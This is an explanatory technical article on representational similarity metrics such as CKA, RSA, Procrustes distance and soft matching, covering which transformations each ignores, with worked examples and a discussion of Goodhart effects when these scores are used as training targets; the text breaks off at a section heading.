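# What representational similarity metrics ignore, and how that matters when networks are trained to score well on them

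## What a similarity score compares and what it can ignore

A representational similarity metric is a formula that scores how alike two systems are internally. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. An experimenter shows both systems the same stimuli, such as photographs, records the activity that each stimulus evokes, and reduces the two recordings to one number. Neuroscientists use these numbers to judge which network best models a brain area. Machine-learning researchers use them to compare networks that differ in size, training data or random starting weights. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, found that researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning do the same kind of work under many different names.

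Comparing outputs would be simpler, but it wouldn't measure how similar two networks are internally. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks can give the same answers with quite different internal activity, or different answers with internal activity that looks similar.

### The representation matrix

A similarity score compares tables of numbers called representations. Each table describes one layer of a network or one brain area, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Each entry is one unit's response to one stimulus. A unit is one artificial neuron, one recorded neuron, or one voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in a scan). If a layer of 512 units responds to 1,000 photographs, its representation X has 1,000 rows and 512 columns.

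A comparison usually starts by centering and normalizing each matrix. Centering subtracts each column's average from that column, which removes the unit's constant background level. Normalization then divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes overall scale, so a network whose activity is uniformly ten times larger than another's no longer looks different for that reason alone.

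Subtracting one matrix from the other doesn't measure how different the two representations are, because the unit in column 7 of one network has no particular relation to the unit in column 7 of the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a shuffled copy of a network. For example, suppose a network has two units, whose centered activities for three stimuli are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its rows are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). The Euclidean distance between the two matrices is 2, the same as the distance between the first matrix and that of a network that doesn't respond to anything.

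A second problem is that matrices from layers of different widths, such as 512 and 768 units, have different shapes, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Researchers can fix this by padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or by compressing both matrices to the same number of columns. They can also replace each matrix with a stimulus-by-stimulus table and compare the tables, which have the same shape however many units each network has.

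The size of a single unit's activity can be as arbitrary as its position. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activity, and halving its outgoing weights then keeps the next layer's input the same. The network computes the same function with a different representation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) proves that the linear changes before a ReLU that the next layer's weights can undo are exactly the reorderings of units combined with positive rescalings of single units.

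### Transformations and invariance classes

A transformation is a rule that turns one representation into another, such as "swap the first two columns" or "multiply everything by three". A metric is invariant to a transformation if applying it to a representation never changes the score. A metric's invariance class is the set of all transformations it is invariant to. Here, a metric "ignores" a change if the change belongs to this set. In symbols, if s(X, Y) is the score for representations X and Y, and T is in the class, then s(T(X), Y) = s(X, Y) for every X and Y.

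A similarity score therefore cannot detect a change to which it is invariant, however large that change is by other measures. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) give an example in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, using EEG, the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They shifted each person's recordings of imagined movements to a common center. Before the shift, a classifier could identify the person from a single trial about 96 percent of the time. Afterwards it did no better than chance. Yet the table of dissimilarities between the movements changed only by rounding error, because the distance they used is invariant to that kind of shift.

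Five kinds of transformation matter for comparing networks.

| Change | In symbols | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | XP, where P is a permutation matrix | Each unit's responses; all distances and angles between stimuli |
| Rotation or reflection | XQ, where QᵀQ = I | All distances and angles between stimuli |
| Overall scaling | aX, where a > 0 | Angles, and the ratios between distances |
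| Rescaling single units | XD, where D is diagonal with positive entries | The pattern of each unit's responses, up to its size |
| Any invertible linear map | XA, where A has an inverse | Whatever a linear readout can extract |

The two-unit example shows how much these differ. Rotating it by 45 degrees changes the rows to roughly (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, −1.41). This preserves every distance between stimuli but changes each unit's pattern of responses. Before the rotation, the first unit responded above its average to stimulus 1 and at its average to stimulus 2. Afterward, it responds above its average to stimulus 1, below it to stimulus 2 and at it to stimulus 3. Tripling the first unit's responses in the original example instead preserves each unit's pattern but changes the geometry. Stimuli 1 and 2 were both about 2.2 from stimulus 3, and tripling moves them to about 6.1 and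 3.6 from it.

Some of these kinds contain others. Reordering is a special case of rotation and reflection (together called orthogonal transformations), and overall scaling is single-unit rescaling with the same factor for every unit. Orthogonal transformations and single-unit rescalings are all invertible linear maps. Neither of these two kinds contains the other, because rotation doesn't stretch anything and positive rescaling doesn't move activity between units.

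Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any invertible linear map breaks down into an orthogonal transformation, a rescaling along the axes, and another orthogonal transformation. A metric that ignores both orthogonal transformations and the scale of individual units must therefore ignore every invertible linear map.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if two networks each have as many linearly independent units as there are stimuli, a metric that ignores invertible linear transformations gives both the same score against any third representation. This is because some invertible linear map turns one network's activation matrix into the other's.

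Researchers disagree about how much a metric should ignore. If someone applies an invertible map A to a layer's activity, the next layer can cancel it by applying the inverse of A to its weights. This suggests that a metric should treat the two versions as the same. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps affect training even if they don't affect the finished function, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to have similar directions of large activity. They would have a metric ignore only rotation and overall scale.

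Even rotation is harmless only at some points in a network. Godfrey and colleagues applied random transformations to a small image classifier just before a ReLU, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers. Reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation did, because once ReLU has set the negative values to zero, no later weights can undo the rotation for all inputs.

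Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, frame the dispute in terms of an observer. Two representations may look distinct to an observer who can apply only a rigid transformation but identical to one who can apply a more flexible map. On this view, we can't say how similar two representations are without specifying which transformations the observer may apply.

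Five metrics recur in the debate. Linear predictivity measures how well a fitted linear map from one representation predicts the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of inner products between stimuli, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two tables of dissimilarities. Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after the best rotation or reflection, and soft matching pairs up individual units. A metric is more permissive when more representations score highly on it, and stricter when fewer do. This depends partly on the metric's invariance class, the set of changes that leave the score unchanged, but two metrics with the same class can still penalize small differences outside that class by different amounts.

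### From measurement to training target

The discussion so far assumes that neither system changes. Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish measuring alignment, where the two systems typically stay as they are and the score describes them, from increasing it, where the score is used to change one of them. In the second case, the system whose representation stays fixed is the reference, and the one whose weights change is the trained network. The reference might be a large network that a smaller one should imitate, or a set of recordings from visual cortex.

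Training by gradient descent requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights, so it can use Pearson correlation but not the rank correlations common in RSA.

The usual recipe adds the score to whatever the network was already learning to do:

L = L_task + λ(1 − s(X, Y))

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss, such as the penalty for misclassifying images. X is the trained network's representation, Y is the reference's, and s is a similarity between 0 and 1. The second term is the alignment loss. Training minimizes the loss, so the formula uses 1 − s, which falls as similarity rises, as *Patch-Level Kernel Alignment for Dense Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) explains for CKA. A distance, such as Procrustes, can replace 1 − s directly.

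The number λ sets the weight of similarity relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, the reference has no influence. At λ = 10, a gain of 0.01 in similarity offsets a rise of 0.1 in the task loss. If similarity and task performance conflict, increasing λ favors similarity at the expense of task performance.

An early example with brain data is *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), which used a loss of this form to make an image network's pattern of similarities more like that of mouse visual cortex. Training without the task term tends to work badly. In *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate the middle layer of a larger one. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, ordinary training on the labels scored 51.0. Training only to match the larger model's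 representation scored 10.7 with CKA and 11.9 with Procrustes distance.

Raising λ doesn't guarantee more of what the designer wanted, either. In a second experiment, Notaro and colleagues trained a decoder with a CKA term that rewarded similarity between different people's representations, at λ = 0, 1, 10 and 30. There was no fixed reference, so the people's representations moved towards one another. The term raised CKA within training batches, but agreement between people on held-out data, measured with RSA, went from 0.153 at λ = 0 to 0.135 at λ = 30. This is weak evidence about networks in general, because the decoder was barely above chance at its task to begin with and the results varied widely between random seeds. Still, it shows how a similarity score can rise in training without a matching rise in the similarity it was meant to represent.

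### Goodhart's law and the open question

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the metric in the loss above ignores all invertible linear maps, and the trained network's representation matches the reference's except that one unit's activations are three times as large. The alignment loss is zero. That is the right result if the designer wanted the same information to be available to a linear readout, but not if the designer wanted the same stimuli to lie close together in both networks. More training won't help, because the alignment loss is already at its minimum and the similarity term no longer changes the weights. Which of the equally rewarded representations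 the network ends up with depends on the task, the architecture and the starting weights.

"Gaming" a similarity score means reaching a high score without acquiring the shared structure that the score was meant to indicate. The word doesn't imply intent, since gradient descent just follows the slope of the loss, which contains no information about what the designer wanted.

A similarity score that seems reliable as a measurement may fail as a training target. Among networks that weren't trained on the score, high similarity might quite reliably indicate shared structure, but training on the score can produce networks unlike any in that sample. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, where optimization leaves the range in which the proxy (here, the score) correlated with the goal (shared structure). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which further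 optimizing the proxy stops helping, from a strong form, in which it makes the true goal worse. Which form occurs depends on how often there are extreme gaps between proxy and goal, compared with extreme values of the goal.

The pressure to score well on a metric can come from researchers' choice of models as well as from gradient descent. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that neuroscientists used linear predictivity as a proxy for similarity to the brain, selected models that scored well on it, and ended up learning about linear regression rather than the brain.

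The obvious remedy is to use a metric that ignores less, and Bhattarai and colleagues argue for this on mathematical grounds. A loss based on a fitted linear projection can reach exactly zero, and a CKA loss can come close to zero, even when the trained network fails to reproduce the reference's inner products between features. If a Procrustes loss is zero, the network must reproduce those inner products.

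A stricter metric also lowers the score for differences that may not matter, such as the order of the units or the axes along which a layer lays out its activity. A network trained to match those too might learn more slowly, get stuck, or perform worse on its task because it is copying accidental features of the reference. Some researchers therefore favor strict metrics as training targets, and others favor looser ones. A third view is that the choice of metric matters little when the task is hard enough, because few good solutions exist. It is still an open question whether training on a stricter metric makes a high score better evidence of shared structure or mostly hinders learning.

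## How the five metrics are computed and which changes each ignores

The five metrics compute similarity in two ways. Linear predictivity, Procrustes distance and soft matching fit a map from one network's units to the other's and measure how well it fits. CKA and RSA compare two stimulus-by-stimulus tables, one for each network, without fitting a map between units. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) draw this distinction in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* and prove that Procrustes distance can be computed either way with the same result.

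In the formulas below, X is again the trained network's representation, Y is the reference's, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix M. The columns of X and Y are centered, which makes any metric ignore constant shifts in a unit's activity, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The descriptions therefore leave that invariance out.

### A four-stimulus example

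A very small reference makes it possible to compute every metric by hand. It has four stimuli and two units:

Y = (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1)

Suppose the stimuli are photographs. The first unit is positive for animals and negative for objects, and the second is positive for outdoor scenes and negative for indoor ones. The two units are uncorrelated. The squared entries sum to 16 for the first unit and 4 for the second, so the first carries 80 percent of the variance.

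Three trained networks differ from this reference in different ways.

- Network (a) rotates the reference by 45 degrees. Its rows are roughly (0.71, 2.12), (2.12, 0.71), (−2.12, −0.71) and (−0.71, −2.12), so each unit now mixes the two variables.
- Network (b) shrinks the first unit until both have the same size. Its rows are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).
- Network (c) has lost the second unit. Its rows are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and it has no information about whether a scene is outdoors.

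### Linear predictivity

When the trained network predicts the reference, linear predictivity is

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

B is a matrix of weights, fitted by least squares, with one column for each unit of the reference. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error in predicting Y with XB to the total squared activity of Y, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

For (a), the best B is the reverse rotation, and R² is 1. For (b), B doubles the first unit and leaves the second alone, and R² is again 1. For (c), the remaining unit predicts the reference's first unit exactly but carries no information about the second. The error is 4 out of 20, so R² is 0.80.

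The score isn't symmetric. The reference contains everything network (c) contains, so it predicts (c) perfectly, with an R² of 1. A training loss based on predicting the trained network from the reference would therefore give a perfect score to a network that kept only part of the reference.

Kornblith and colleagues show that the linear regression score ignores invertible linear maps of the predictor X but not of the target Y. Sources that seem to disagree about its invariance can therefore both be right. Almudévar and Ortega list it as invariant to invertible linear maps, while the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists only rotations and overall scaling. An invertible map of X doesn't change the score because B can undo it, but an invertible map of Y can change how much each part of the target counts. If the reference's second unit were ten times larger, its squared activity would be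 400 instead of 4, and the R² of network (c) would drop from 0.80 to 16/416, or about 0.04. When the reference is the target, as it usually is in an alignment loss, any invertible linear map of the trained network's representation leaves the score unchanged.

Three common variants change this picture.

The first is averaging over units. The formula above pools the error over all target units, so large units count for more. Many studies instead score each target unit separately and take the mean. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean correlation between predicted and actual units. A mean of per-unit R² values gives network (c) a score of 0.5, because it predicts one unit perfectly and the other not at all. Averaging stops the size of the target's units from affecting the score, but makes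 the score depend on the target's axes. If the target were rotated by 45 degrees, (c) would predict each of its units with an R² of 0.80, and the average would rise to 0.80.

A ridge penalty matters more for the invariance class. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights in B to the error that the fit minimizes. This discourages the large weights that a predictor unit with small activity needs to contribute to the prediction. Rotating the predictor doesn't change the penalty, since rotation preserves the size of the weights, but rescaling single units does. With λ = 4, the reference predicts itself with an R² of only 0.918. Network (a) gets the same score, (b) gets 0.75, and (c) gets 0.768. This modest penalty reverses the order of (b) and (c), even though (b) still contains everything needed to reconstruct the reference.

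With λ fixed, even overall scaling affects the score, because the same penalty affects a weaker signal more. Tuning λ on separate data largely removes this effect. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, chose λ from eight values between 0.0001 and 10,000 when they predicted brain scans from image networks. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, used λ = 100 by default.

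The third variant, cross-validation, fits B on some stimuli and computes R² on others, so a network with many units can't score well merely by having enough weights to fit any data. The score can then be negative, if the prediction is worse than guessing each unit's average. Cross-validation doesn't shrink the invariance class, because an unpenalized fit can undo an invertible map on the training stimuli, and the same correction works on the test stimuli if there are enough training stimuli to determine B.

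### Centered kernel alignment

The tables of inner products that CKA compares are called Gram matrices: K = XXᵀ for the trained network and L = YYᵀ for the reference. An entry is large and positive when two stimuli push the same units in the same directions. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the norms of both tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

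The first form is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as a long vector, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it. The second form gives the same number from tables of units rather than stimuli, and is quicker to compute when there are fewer units than stimuli. Its numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between every unit in X and every unit in Y.

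For network (b), the first units of the two networks have an inner product of 8 and the second units have one of 4. The cross terms are zero, so the numerator is 8² + 4² = 80. The norm of XᵀX is √(4² + 4²) = 5.66, the norm of YᵀY is √(16² + 4²) = 16.49, and CKA is 80 / (5.66 × 16.49) = 0.857. For network (c), the only nonzero inner product is 16, so CKA is 256 / (16 × 16.49) = 0.970. Network (a) has the same Gram matrix as the reference, so its CKA is 1.

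CKA is symmetric. It ignores rotation, reflection and reordering of the units, because none of these changes an inner product between stimuli, and it ignores overall scaling, because it divides by the norms. The only other linear change it ignores is adding or removing silent units. A CKA of exactly 1 requires the two Gram matrices to be proportional, and two representations with proportional Gram matrices can differ only in these ways.

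Two networks can hold the same linearly recoverable information and still have a low CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that an exact linear correspondence between two representations doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because rescaling or duplicating units changes how much each feature contributes to the Gram matrix. In the example, if a trained network has one copy of the reference's first unit and four copies of its second, the four copies contribute as much to the Gram matrix as one unit of twice the size. The two variables then contribute equally, and CKA is 0.857, as for network (b). If the second unit grows without limit while the first stays fixed, CKA falls towards 4/16.49, or 0.24, but linear predictivity stays at 1.

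Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different kernel, or measure of similarity between stimuli. The most common is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, which falls off with distance. CKA with this kernel is still invariant to rotation, but it is invariant to overall scaling only if the width of the Gaussian scales with the data. Kornblith and colleagues ensured this by setting the width to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli. Taking the arccosine of CKA turns it into an angle, which satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. The angle ignores the same changes as the version of CKA it is computed from.

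### Representational similarity analysis

RSA leaves more choices open than CKA does. *ReSi* (2024) writes it as two functions, one inside the other. The inner function takes the activity evoked by two stimuli and returns their dissimilarity. The outer function compares the resulting tables. The steps are:

1. Compute the dissimilarity between every pair of stimuli in X, which gives a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
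2. Do the same for Y.
3. List the entries above the diagonal of each table, one for each pair of stimuli.
4. Correlate the two lists.

With squared Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, the reference's values for pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 are 4, 16, 20, 20, 16 and 4. Network (a) gives the same list because rotation preserves distances, so its score, the Pearson correlation with the reference's list, is 1. Network (b) gives 4, 4, 8, 8, 4 and 4, and scores 0.693. Network (c) represents stimuli 1 and 2 identically, and likewise 3 and 4, so it gives 0, 16, 16, 16, 16 and 0, and scores 0.971.

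This version is symmetric and, like CKA, ignores rotation, reflection, reordering and overall scaling. Other common choices of dissimilarity and correlation give RSA different invariances, so Klabunde and colleagues mark them as dependent on the similarity function.

Correlation distance, a popular measure of dissimilarity, is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two stimuli's activity across units. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give it as their example in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and Wu and colleagues also use it. Multiplying one stimulus's row by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every unit's response to it, doesn't change the distance, so the measure ignores how strongly a stimulus drives the network as a whole. It doesn't ignore rotation, because computing a correlation involves subtracting the average across units, which a rotation changes.

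In the example, the first unit of the reference responds more than the second to both stimuli 1 and 2, so the correlation between those stimuli is 1 and their distance is 0. After the rotation, the second unit responds more to stimulus 1 and the first more to stimulus 2, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 2. With correlation distance, RSA between the reference and its rotated copy is −0.5. This case is extreme because there are only two units, and the correlation between two pairs of numbers, when defined, is always 1 or −1. With hundreds of units the disturbance is often much smaller, and it depends on how much of the activity consists of all units rising and falling together. RSA with correlation distance is strictly invariant only to orthogonal transformations that do not change the direction in which all units rise and fall together, although Wu and colleagues describe it as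 invariant to orthogonal transformations in general.

RSA can ignore a wider class of changes when it uses Mahalanobis distance, which divides each direction of activity by its variability before measuring distances. If that variability is estimated from the same units without regularization, any invertible linear map changes the activity and its variability together and leaves the distances unchanged, so RSA ignores all such maps.

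The outer function also affects what a metric ignores. Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to every entry of a table. If we add four units to the reference, each with an activity of 10 for a different stimulus and 0 for the rest, every squared distance rises by 200. The Pearson correlation with the original table is exactly 1, even though most of the activity now indicates only which photograph is on the screen. CKA between the two is 0.744. Cosine similarity would also fall below 1, because it doesn't subtract the mean.

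Spearman correlation, the traditional choice in neuroscience, compares ranks, so it ignores any change that preserves the order of the dissimilarities, such as taking their square roots. In the example, networks (b) and (c) both get a Spearman score of 0.866 because each merges two of the three levels of distance in the reference, which is the only change that ranks can detect here. Scores based on ranks can also violate the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues found that RSA with Spearman correlation violated it for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of 48 mouse brain regions.

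RSA is equivalent to linear CKA when it uses tables of squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the mean of each row and column, and compares the tables with cosine similarity instead of correlation. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this numerically. They also optimized artificial data to reach various combinations of scores, and found that two ordinary versions of RSA, without that centering, were mostly independent of CKA, so a high score on one didn't guarantee a high score on the other. Two versions of RSA could disagree even when they differed only in how they compared the tables. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a network was trained "with RSA" unless they also know which dissimilarity and correlation were used.

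### Procrustes distance and Normalized Bures Similarity

The formula for Procrustes distance is

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖, where QᵀQ = I

There is no need to search for the best Q. Multiplying out the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice a term that measures the overlap between XQ and Y, and the largest possible overlap is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.) Writing nuc(M) for that sum, the distance is

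d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY)

Computing the metric means forming XᵀY, adding up its singular values, and substituting the sum into the second formula. This formula also works when the networks have different numbers of units, and it gives the same result as padding the narrower network with silent units.

The Procrustes distance is symmetric. It ignores rotation, reflection and reordering, but not overall scaling, so a network whose activity is twice as large as the reference's has a nonzero distance from it. Harvey and colleagues note that two representations have a Procrustes distance of zero if and only if their tables of Euclidean distances are identical.

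In the example, the distance from the reference is 0 for network (a). For (b), ‖X‖² is 8, ‖Y‖² is 20 and the singular values are 8 and 4, so d² = 8 + 20 − 24 = 4. For (c), d² = 16 + 20 − 32 = 4. The distance is 2 in both cases. Reducing the first unit's activity from 2 to 1 moves every stimulus by a distance of 1, and so does removing the second unit.

To ignore overall scaling, one divides out the sizes of the two matrices. The result is a cosine:

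NBS = nuc(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Normalized Bures Similarity (NBS) comes from separate work on comparing Gram matrices. Harvey and colleagues proved that it equals the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, which is the smallest angle that any rotation can achieve between the two representations. NBS is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. It is 12 / (2.83 × 4.47) = 0.949 for network (b) and 16 / (4 × 4.47) = 0.894 for network (c). The two networks no longer tie because (b) is a smaller representation overall and normalization scales it up to fit.

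Some papers report the angle itself, or convert it into a score by dividing it by 90 degrees and subtracting the result from 1. Cloos and colleagues use this score, which would be 0.795 for (b) and 0.705 for (c). The ordering stays the same because the angle rises whenever the cosine falls, but the scores are a good deal lower. Other conversions change the properties of the score. Gröger and colleagues divide the unnormalized distance by the norm of one of the two representations and subtract the result from 1, so their score depends on overall scale and on which network comes second. Wu and colleagues rotate X onto Y and then take the mean correlation between corresponding units. Correlation ignores the scale of each unit's responses, so this would give network (b) a perfect 1, where NBS gives 0.949.

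NBS and CKA have the same invariance class and give a perfect score to exactly the same pairs of representations, but their scores for other pairs can differ widely. Harvey and colleagues derived loose limits on this difference. For two representations that each vary along two directions, a CKA of 0.857 guarantees only that NBS is at least 0.65. In their simulations, the two scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three.

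### Generalized shape metrics

Procrustes distance is one member of a family that Williams and colleagues call generalized shape metrics. To build one, choose a preprocessing step and a set G of allowed transformations, and take the smallest distance that any transformation in G can achieve:

d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖XT − Y‖

where X and Y now stand for the preprocessed matrices. Williams and colleagues prove that this is a proper distance, symmetric and consistent with the triangle inequality, if G satisfies two conditions. It must be a group, meaning that one can undo any allowed transformation by another allowed one and can chain two together without leaving the set. And every transformation in it must preserve distances. For linear maps, the second condition leaves only rotations, reflections and sets of these, such as the reorderings.

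The formula gives Procrustes distance when G contains all orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections). If G contains only reorderings, the formula gives a stricter distance that matches each unit to a single partner. This stricter distance is never smaller than Procrustes distance, because every reordering is also an orthogonal transformation and the minimum is therefore taken over fewer options.

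General invertible linear maps don't preserve distances, so they can't go into G. Williams and colleagues instead account for them by whitening each representation before alignment. Whitening rescales a representation so that every direction has the same variance. This removes every effect of an invertible linear map except a rotation, which Procrustes alignment then removes. In the example, whitening makes network (b) and the reference identical. A parameter α controls the amount of whitening. At α = 1 there is none, and the metric is angular Procrustes distance. At α = 0 the whitening is complete, and the metric ignores every invertible linear map. Values in between penalize differences in scale along each direction to varying degrees. This provides a symmetric alternative to linear predictivity.

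The framework also covers layers whose units have a spatial arrangement, such as convolutional layers, which apply each filter at every position in an image. Flattening such a layer into one long row of units lets a rotation mix activity from different positions, so a scrambled picture can count as equivalent to an intact one. Williams and colleagues propose a version that allows rotations among filters but only shifts across positions. In practice the best shift was usually close to zero, so one can leave it out.

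### Soft matching

When the two networks have the same number of units, soft matching amounts to the reordering distance just described, and standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly without trying every order. A strict pairing leaves some units unmatched if the sizes differ.

Khosla and Williams solve this by letting a unit match several others partially. Each of the n units in X has a weight of 1/n, and each of the m units in Y has a weight of 1/m, so each network's weights sum to 1. A soft matching is an n-by-m table P of non-negative numbers, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight linking unit i of X to unit j of Y. Every row must sum to 1/n and every column to 1/m. For example, if X has two units and Y has three, each unit in X has a weight of 1/2 and each unit in Y has a weight of 1/3. One soft matching links each unit in X to a different unit in Y with weight 1/3,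 and links both units in X to the remaining unit in Y with weight 1/6 each.

The soft matching distance is the cost of the cheapest such table:

d(X, Y)² = min over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the column of unit i's responses in X, and yⱼ is the column of unit j's responses in Y. This is an optimal transport problem, and the theory of such problems guarantees that the distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. When n = m, at least one optimal plan splits no unit, so the distance equals the reordering distance divided by √n.

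The alternative is to score correlation. If every column is first rescaled to length 1, then the inner product of xᵢ and yⱼ is the correlation between the two units, and

mean matched correlation = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

For columns of length 1, the same table P gives the smallest distance and the largest correlation.

In network (a), both rotated units have a correlation of 0.894 with the reference's first unit. Their correlations with the second unit are 0.447 and −0.447. The correlations in the best pairing are 0.894 and 0.447, which average to a score of 0.671. Network (b) scores 1 because correlation doesn't depend on a unit's scale. The single unit in network (c) must split its weight equally between the reference's two units. It has a correlation of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so the network scores 0.5.

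Both forms ignore reordering but not rotation. Mean matched correlation also ignores positive rescaling of each unit separately, because the first step removes it. The distance is computed on the raw activities, so it does not ignore this rescaling, and network (b) is at a distance of 1.41 from the reference. Scaling each whole matrix to length 1 beforehand makes the distance ignore overall scaling, but not the rescaling of one unit relative to another. Wu and colleagues choose the pairing by distance, without first rescaling the columns, and then score it by correlation. Changing a unit's scale can therefore change which partner it gets, even though the score is a correlation.

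Mean matched correlation also depends on the sign of each unit's response. If network (b)'s second unit responded positively to indoor scenes instead of outdoor ones, the score would fall from 1 to 0, because the two matched pairs would have correlations of 1 and −1. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distance ignore this flip because it is a reflection.

Because the weights are fixed, the soft matching score depends on how many units carry each kind of response. The network with one copy of the reference's first unit and four of its second scores 0.7, since three-fifths of the first unit's weight must come from units uncorrelated with it. Khosla and Williams chose this constraint because a simpler rule, which matches each unit in X to the unit in Y it correlates with best, isn't symmetric and makes wide networks look similar to everything. In their example, two three-unit networks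 have nothing in common, and a six-unit network contains both. The simpler rule scores each small network as perfectly similar to the large one, while soft matching gives 0.5. A later variant, partial soft matching, can leave some units unmatched.

### Losing a variable and rescaling one

Most people would readily judge network (b) to be closer to the reference than network (c), because (b) keeps both variables and changes their relative size, while (c) has lost the variable that distinguishes indoors from outdoors, and no later layer can recover it. Yet CKA gives (c) the higher score, 0.970 versus 0.857 for (b), and so does RSA with Pearson correlation, 0.971 versus 0.693. If training could reach only these two networks, a CKA loss would favor (c).

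For any reference with two uncorrelated units, CKA scores dropping the smaller unit above giving both units equal variance whenever the smaller unit has less than about 41 percent of the larger one's variance (the exact figure is √2 − 1). In the example it has 25 percent. The reversal happens because CKA puts more weight on high-variance directions, and that weighting is central to the case for strict metrics. NBS ranks (b) above (c) here, but it also gives a higher score to the network that has lost a variable when the smaller unit has less than about 17 percent of the larger one's variance (the square of √2 − 1). Real representations often have many directions with far less variance than the largest, so normalized Procrustes distance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Unpenalized linear predictivity never has the problem, because it doesn't penalize rescaling.

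### Why there is no single ladder from permissive to strict

The metrics can be ordered by how flexible a map they allow, with linear predictivity first, then Procrustes distance, then soft matching. Wu and colleagues introduce them in terms of this flexibility. The order holds for the leftover error on the same two matrices of equal width, because the best linear map leaves no more error than the best rotation, which leaves no more than the best reordering.

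The order of strictness breaks down for the scores that people report. Mean matched correlation gives network (b) a perfect score and marks down network (a), while CKA and NBS do the opposite, so neither set of perfect scores contains the other. Replacing a CKA loss with a matched-correlation loss would therefore penalize rotations but stop penalizing changes in the relative size of units. A metric that ignored both kinds of change would ignore every invertible linear map, so it would not be a moderate compromise. In such cases, which metric is stricter depends on which differences a trained network is likely to have.

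The table gives the scores for the main versions of each metric. The two rows marked as distances use unnormalized activities, and lower values in those rows mean greater similarity.

| Metric | Symmetric? | Changes to the trained network that it ignores | (a) Rotated | (b) Rescaled | (c) Unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity (R² predicting the reference) | No | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
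| Linear predictivity with ridge penalty, λ = 4 | No | Rotation, reflection, reordering | 0.918 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| CKA | Yes | Rotation, reflection, reordering, overall scaling | 1 | 0.857 | 0.970 |
| RSA (squared Euclidean, Pearson) | Yes | Rotation, reflection, reordering, overall scaling | 1 | 0.693 | 0.971 |
| RSA (squared Euclidean, Spearman) | Yes | Rotation, reflection, reordering, overall scaling | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
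| Procrustes (distance) | Yes | Rotation, reflection, reordering | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| NBS (cosine of angular Procrustes) | Yes | Rotation, reflection, reordering, overall scaling | 1 | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| Soft matching (distance) | Yes | Reordering | 2.42 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Soft matching (mean matched correlation) | Yes | Reordering, positive rescaling of single units | 0.671 | 1 | 0.5 |

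## The case for strict metrics: fewer ways to score well without shared structure

The argument for strict metrics is that a high score is better evidence of shared structure when fewer representations can reach it. This matters most in training, because a strict metric leaves gradient descent fewer high-scoring solutions that lack the structure the designer wanted.

### High regression scores from the wrong circuit

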